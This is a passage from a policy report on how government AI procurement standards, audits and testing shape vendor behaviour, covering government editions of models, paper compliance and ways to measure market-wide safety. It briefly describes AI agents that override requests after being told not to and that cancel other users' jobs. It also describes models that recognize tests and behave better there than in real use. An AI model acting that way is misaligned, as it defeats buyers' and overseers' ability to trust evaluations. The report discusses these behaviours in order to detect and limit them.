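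The Accord also lets each company hire its own auditor, which could favour lenient ones. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The concern is reasonable, although auditors have a commercial interest in keeping out cheaper competitors. The reported commitments don't require an auditor to forfeit its fee if it misses a problem.

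GSA could link the audits to purchasing by asking for the auditor's report before renewing an agreement. It would have to accept equivalent audits from vendors outside the Accord, such as Microsoft and Perplexity, or stop buying from them. It would also need to check what the auditor had examined. The Accord's monitoring controls focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining access to systems in unintended ways. A company could get a good report on all of these and still sell agents that cancel each other's work.

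### Training to the test

A vendor that knows the test can train its model to pass it. Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish 74 of their scenarios, which will help other researchers but also let any developer train on them. A higher score could then mean that a model has become more cooperative or only that it has learned those 74 cases. A buyer can tell which by writing new scenarios of the same kind and keeping them secret. If a model does much better on the published ones, its developer has probably trained it on them, deliberately or not.

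Training to the test does little harm if the test covers the behaviour the buyer wants. In the clinic setting, adding three instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's rate. A clinic with the same problem would benefit, even though Paliskara and colleagues wrote the instructions after seeing how the agents failed. Instructions worked less well in the group-order test, where agents kept overriding requests after being told not to.

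A harder problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. Invented names, unusually tidy files or a conveniently placed temptation can reveal that a situation is a test. This can happen without the vendor intending it, because a model rewarded for good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests may learn to behave well only in those situations.

Buyers can make tests harder for an agent to recognize as tests by basing them on real work, with names and private details changed. They can also run an obviously artificial version of a scenario alongside a realistic one. If the agent behaves much better in the artificial version, its other test results probably overstate how well it behaves. But no set of tests can rule out the possibility that the agent recognizes all of them.

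For this reason, the sample clause also applies the 2% limit to real use. A vendor then gains less from an agent that behaves well only in tests, if the buyer can find the breaches. An agent that cancels another user's job leaves a record. A failure to report a problem is much harder to find, because if every agent ignored the problem, the logs may not show it.

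## How vendors comply without changing their main product, and how to detect it

Even a well-written standard can leave the wider market unchanged. A vendor can make a separate version for the buyer, comply only on paper, stop selling to the buyer, or sell it compliant products that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

### Government editions of AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer government editions. Some differ from the ordinary product only in where the model runs and who can use it, while others also behave differently.

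In January 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own Microsoft Azure cloud. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches a version of ChatGPT just for governments* describes this as the main difference from ChatGPT Enterprise, the edition for companies. ChatGPT Gov offered GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, under the company's usual usage policies, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*. That June, OpenAI (2025) also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis", but did not explain how they would differ.

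Anthropic has described a larger difference in behaviour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the public version of Claude: training to follow human values and intentions, safeguards that can stop harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy that users must accept. Claude Gov, the edition for national security agencies, has different safeguards and a looser usage policy. In its complaint against the Defense Department, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had fine-tuned a version of Claude for classified networks, and that Claude Gov is "less prone to refuse requests" that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians, such as help with military operations.

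A separate version can have fewer restrictions than the main product if the buyer wants that. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* reports that, during the dispute with Anthropic, a defence official told Axios that the government might force the company to adapt its model "without any safeguards".

The two companies disagree about how safe these editions are. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* promises the same safety testing that Anthropic's other models receive. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that other developers have "reduced or removed" guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was defending a deal it had signed just as Anthropic lost its own. Neither company published test results to support its claim.

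OpenAI said it would not give the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It supplies its models only through the cloud, where it runs and updates its own classifiers, programs that look for prohibited uses. OpenAI can therefore set different filters for the department without training a different model.

Some government offerings are closer to the ordinary product. In November 2026, Anthropic made three Claude models available to verified government security teams in Amazon's GovCloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The differences it describes are in hosting and access. For example, US citizens operate the data centres, and approved teams can use the models on data subject to defence export rules. Agencies can also buy the same products that companies buy. The discount in Anthropic's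 *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) covers Claude Enterprise and direct access to the models, as well as Claude for Government.

### Why filters are cheaper than training

A vendor can change a model's behaviour for one customer by adding a filter or a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each user's request). Both leave the model itself unchanged, so the vendor can run the same model for every customer.

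Complying through a system prompt can cost very little. If 3.4 million government workers each made 100 requests a year, a 400-token system prompt would add 136 billion tokens, which would cost $136,000 a year at $1 per million tokens. The vendor would also have to write and test the prompt, but that would probably cost much less than the $30 million for a separate version in the earlier examples.

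Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. A vendor that trains a version for one buyer has to test and run that version separately, and repeat much of the work whenever it releases a new model.

Separate versions are therefore more likely in AI than in buildings, where every green project needs its own design and materials. A vendor can create a separate version by writing a system prompt, which requires no new materials and builds hardly any of the shared skills that may have helped green building spread in California.

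### When keeping two versions costs too much

Some requirements apply to training. Suppose a buyer will accept only models whose developers removed detailed information about biological weapons from the training data. A filter could block many dangerous answers, but it wouldn't satisfy the requirement. To make a separate version, the developer would have to train a second model from scratch.

If a separate version cost $500 million, no developer would build one for a buyer worth $320 million a year, which is 0.8% of the profit estimated earlier for a vendor of Anthropic's size. The developer would change its main product if that cost less than $320 million in total, and otherwise refuse. A requirement that is expensive to confine to one customer rules out a separate version, but it doesn't make the buyer's business more valuable.

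Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that is already trained, costs less than training a new one, but the developer has to repeat it for each release. If a developer released four models a year and spent $10 million on fine-tuning and testing an extra version of each, the extra versions would cost $40 million a year. A developer with an annual profit of $40 billion would rather change its main product if that reduced its profit from other customers by less than about 0.1%.

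Developers sometimes maintain a differently trained version anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Anthropic had a good reason to, since it did not want to give the public the permissions it gave the military.

### Detecting and limiting a separate version

The best evidence of a separate version is that the government and public products behave differently when a tester gives them the same prompts. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester has to repeat each prompt and check that the difference between the products is larger than chance would produce. A different model name or release date is weaker evidence, because it may reflect only a delay in government approval.

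A buyer can respond with a same-product term in the contract, which would require the vendor to supply the same model, system prompt and safeguards that its commercial customers get, apart from listed differences in hosting, access and security. The vendor would also have to disclose any other difference and provide test scores for both versions.

This term can drive a vendor away. In the earlier example, where the buyer had a 10% share and other customers strongly disliked its requirement, the vendor complied only because it could make a separate version. If the buyer ruled that out, the vendor would refuse. A buyer that mainly wants a safe product for itself should allow separate versions and require only the disclosure.

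### Compliance on paper

Paper compliance is most tempting when real compliance is expensive and the buyer rarely checks. Suppose meeting a standard costs $20 million a year, writing convincing documents costs $1 million, and the contract brings in $50 million in profit before these costs. If detection would only lose the vendor that profit, paper compliance is more profitable than meeting the standard as long as the chance of detection is below 38%. If the vendor would also have to repay $50 million, the threshold falls to 19%.

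The GSA AI clause leaves vendors some room to comply without changing their main product. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must demonstrate compliance through flowdowns, subcontractors' attestations and records of due diligence. These can show that a contractor asked its suppliers the right questions, but not how the model behaves. Will says contractors must also provide their testing methods for the "unbiased AI principles" on request, but the methods are useful only if someone also sees the results.

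One sign of paper compliance is that a vendor's documents improve while its test scores stay the same. Another is that its documents don't change when the model does. Neither is proof, because a vendor whose product already met the standard would also only need to document that. The buyer has to test whether the product meets the standard now.

A contract can counter compliance that exists only on paper by requiring the vendor to hand over its test cases, the exact model version and the full record of answers. The buyer then reruns a random sample of the tests and reclaims part of the payment if the results don't match. Vendors may object that the tests are trade secrets, and Crowell & Moring noted that the June draft of GSA's clause exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties. An independent tester could examine the tests under a confidentiality agreement.

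### Withdrawal from the buyer's market

A vendor withdraws when even the cheapest way to comply costs more than the buyer's business is worth. It may do so without an announcement, by letting a contract expire or keeping its newest model off the buyer's price list.

A vendor may also move its government sales from GSA to other contracts, as companies warned in their comments on GSA's June draft. Will quotes Palantir's comment that the clause would "significantly undermine the value of GSA contract vehicles". A company can make such a threat without intending to carry it out, so stronger evidence would be a fall in AI sales through GSA while the same agencies bought more AI through other contracts.

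No contract term can make an unwilling vendor bid. But the government can stop vendors from avoiding its requirements by selling through contracts that lack them if it puts the same requirements in every contract. It can also require vendors to give several months' notice before leaving, continue the service during that time and return the agency's data in a usable form. The Defense Department took more than six months to move most of its classified work off Claude, so 30 days' notice would be too short for a large user.

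The buyer may want a vendor with an unsafe model to withdraw, if a safer vendor gets the work. To find out whether it has lost careful vendors instead, the buyer can ask vendors that stopped bidding why they left and test their public models.

### Moving existing compliant supply to the buyer

If a vendor already makes a product that meets the standard but can't easily make more, its cheapest response is to send the buyer units that other customers would have received. Firms that won green contracts could have done this, but their private sales rose, which suggests that they mostly didn't. Chiappinelli and colleagues found that winners instead replaced conventional products with green ones within their federal sales.

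AI vendors are most likely to run short of computing capacity or skilled staff. For example, OpenAI promised to keep safety and alignment researchers with security clearances involved in its Pentagon work. Unless it hired more of them, those researchers would have less time for its other products.

A vendor that sells both a cautious model and a less restricted one can comply even more easily, by putting the buyer on the cautious model and changing nothing else. The buyer gets what it asked for, but the vendor hasn't made any model safer.

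Buyers can detect redirected supply by comparing their own compliant purchases with the vendor's total compliant sales. If their purchases rise and total sales don't, other customers are getting less. Longer waits for safety testing or higher prices for private customers would also suggest redirection. A contract could require the vendor to report its compliant sales or testing capacity every year. A buyer that wants more capacity may also have to commit to buying for several years, because a vendor won't train new testers for a contract that could end in six months.

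### Measuring selection and adaptation

To find out whether a standard changed the market, someone has to measure how safe each vendor's product is and how much of the market it serves. The score could be the percentage of secret test cases that a model handles safely. Multiplying each vendor's score by its market share and adding the results gives the market's average safety score. A change in that average has two parts:

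- Selection = the sum of (new share − old share) × old score
- Adaptation = the sum of new share × (new score − old score)

Suppose vendors A and B each start with half the market. A then improves its product but loses some sales to B.

| Vendor | Share | Score | Selection | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% → 40% | 60 → 70 | −6 | 4 |
| B | 50% → 60% | 80 → 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Market | 100% | 70 → 76 | 2 | 4 |

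The average rises by 6 points, of which 2 come from customers moving to the safer vendor and 4 from A's improvement. Evolutionary biologists use the same arithmetic, called the Price equation, to separate natural selection from changes between parents and offspring.

The split between selection and adaptation depends somewhat on how one values the sales that moved. If one uses A's new score instead of its old one, selection accounts for 1 point and adaptation for 5, because B's advantage had shrunk by then. An analyst should report both versions if the difference matters.

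Shares should be based on use rather than revenue, because revenue gives too little weight to a government that pays half price. Tokens are one measure of use, although models may need different numbers of tokens for the same task.

The formula can also show an improvement when a vendor has only added a separate version and left its main product unchanged. The table would show the same new score of 70 for A if a quarter of A's sales were a government edition that scored 100 and the rest were its old product, still at 60. Each version therefore needs its own score, and the analyst should calculate a second average that excludes the buyer's purchases.

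The next table shows why the second average helps. A and B again start at 50% each, and the buyer is a government that makes up 10% of the market and buys from A. Other customers keep their current vendor, except in the last row.

| What happens | Average for everyone | Average for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 70 | 71.1 |
| A raises its main product to 70 | 75 | 75.6 |
| A makes a separate version that scores 70 | 71 | 71.1 |
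| A complies only on paper | 70 | 71.1 |
| A withdraws and the government moves to B | 72 | 71.1 |
| B has no spare capacity, so it serves the government and sends other customers to A | 70 | 68.9 |

Only the change to vendor A's main product makes other customers safer. A separate version and a withdrawal both raise the average across all customers, so a government that tracked only that average could wrongly conclude that its standard had spread.

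### A study design

These calculations describe what changed but not whether the standard caused it. AI models change quickly, and scores may rise without any action by the government. A study could deal with this by testing public and government versions before and after a rule takes effect, and using vendors outside the rule as controls. Suppose it found these scores:

| Product | Before | After | Change |
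|---|---|---|---|
| Government versions from vendors under the rule | 70 | 82 | 12 |
| Public versions from the same vendors | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Public versions from vendors outside the rule | 68 | 71 | 3 |

If all the products would otherwise have improved by 3 points, the rule added 9 points to the government versions and only 1 to the public ones. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Chiappinelli and colleagues used a version that relies on firms winning their first green contracts in different years. Vendors with older federal contracts also come under OMB's AI policy at different times, so a similar comparison might work.

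Researchers should run the "before" test ahead of a rule's first draft. GSA published its first draft in March 2026 and its final clause about seven months later, so a vendor could have changed its model well before the clause took effect. Running the test several times before the draft would also let researchers check whether the two groups of vendors were already improving at different speeds.

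Choosing the controls is harder because only a few companies make frontier models, and most of the leading ones sell to the government. Those that don't may be foreign or much smaller. They may also copy a safety improvement from a competitor, which would make the rule's effect look smaller than it was. With so few vendors, it would be hard to rule out chance even if the study found a large effect.

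Testing something the rule doesn't mention is a useful check. The GSA AI clause covers accuracy but not whether agents keep agreements with each other. If vendors under the rule improved equally on both compared with the controls, the clause probably wasn't the main reason they improved.

### Missing data

Outside researchers can't run the full study yet because they lack access to some government versions of models. Anthropic, for example, limits Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments. An agency with the right clearances could run the tests and publish only the scores, without revealing what it uses the model for.

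There are also no public figures for how much customers use each version. Anthropic reports that about 500 government organizations use Claude and that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February. It doesn't give the number of users or say how many organizations use the ordinary product.

Vendors haven't published what it costs to maintain a government edition, so buyers can't tell how easily a vendor could confine a new requirement to that edition. A developer may also retire a model before anyone has tested it, so buyers could ask vendors to keep each retired version available to testers for a year or two.

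GSA could start by comparing the models it already buys with their public versions. The AI clause gives it the right to test the models it buys, and it can pay for access to the public versions like any other customer. If it ran the same secret test on both every three months and published the scores, researchers would have a baseline before the next rule.
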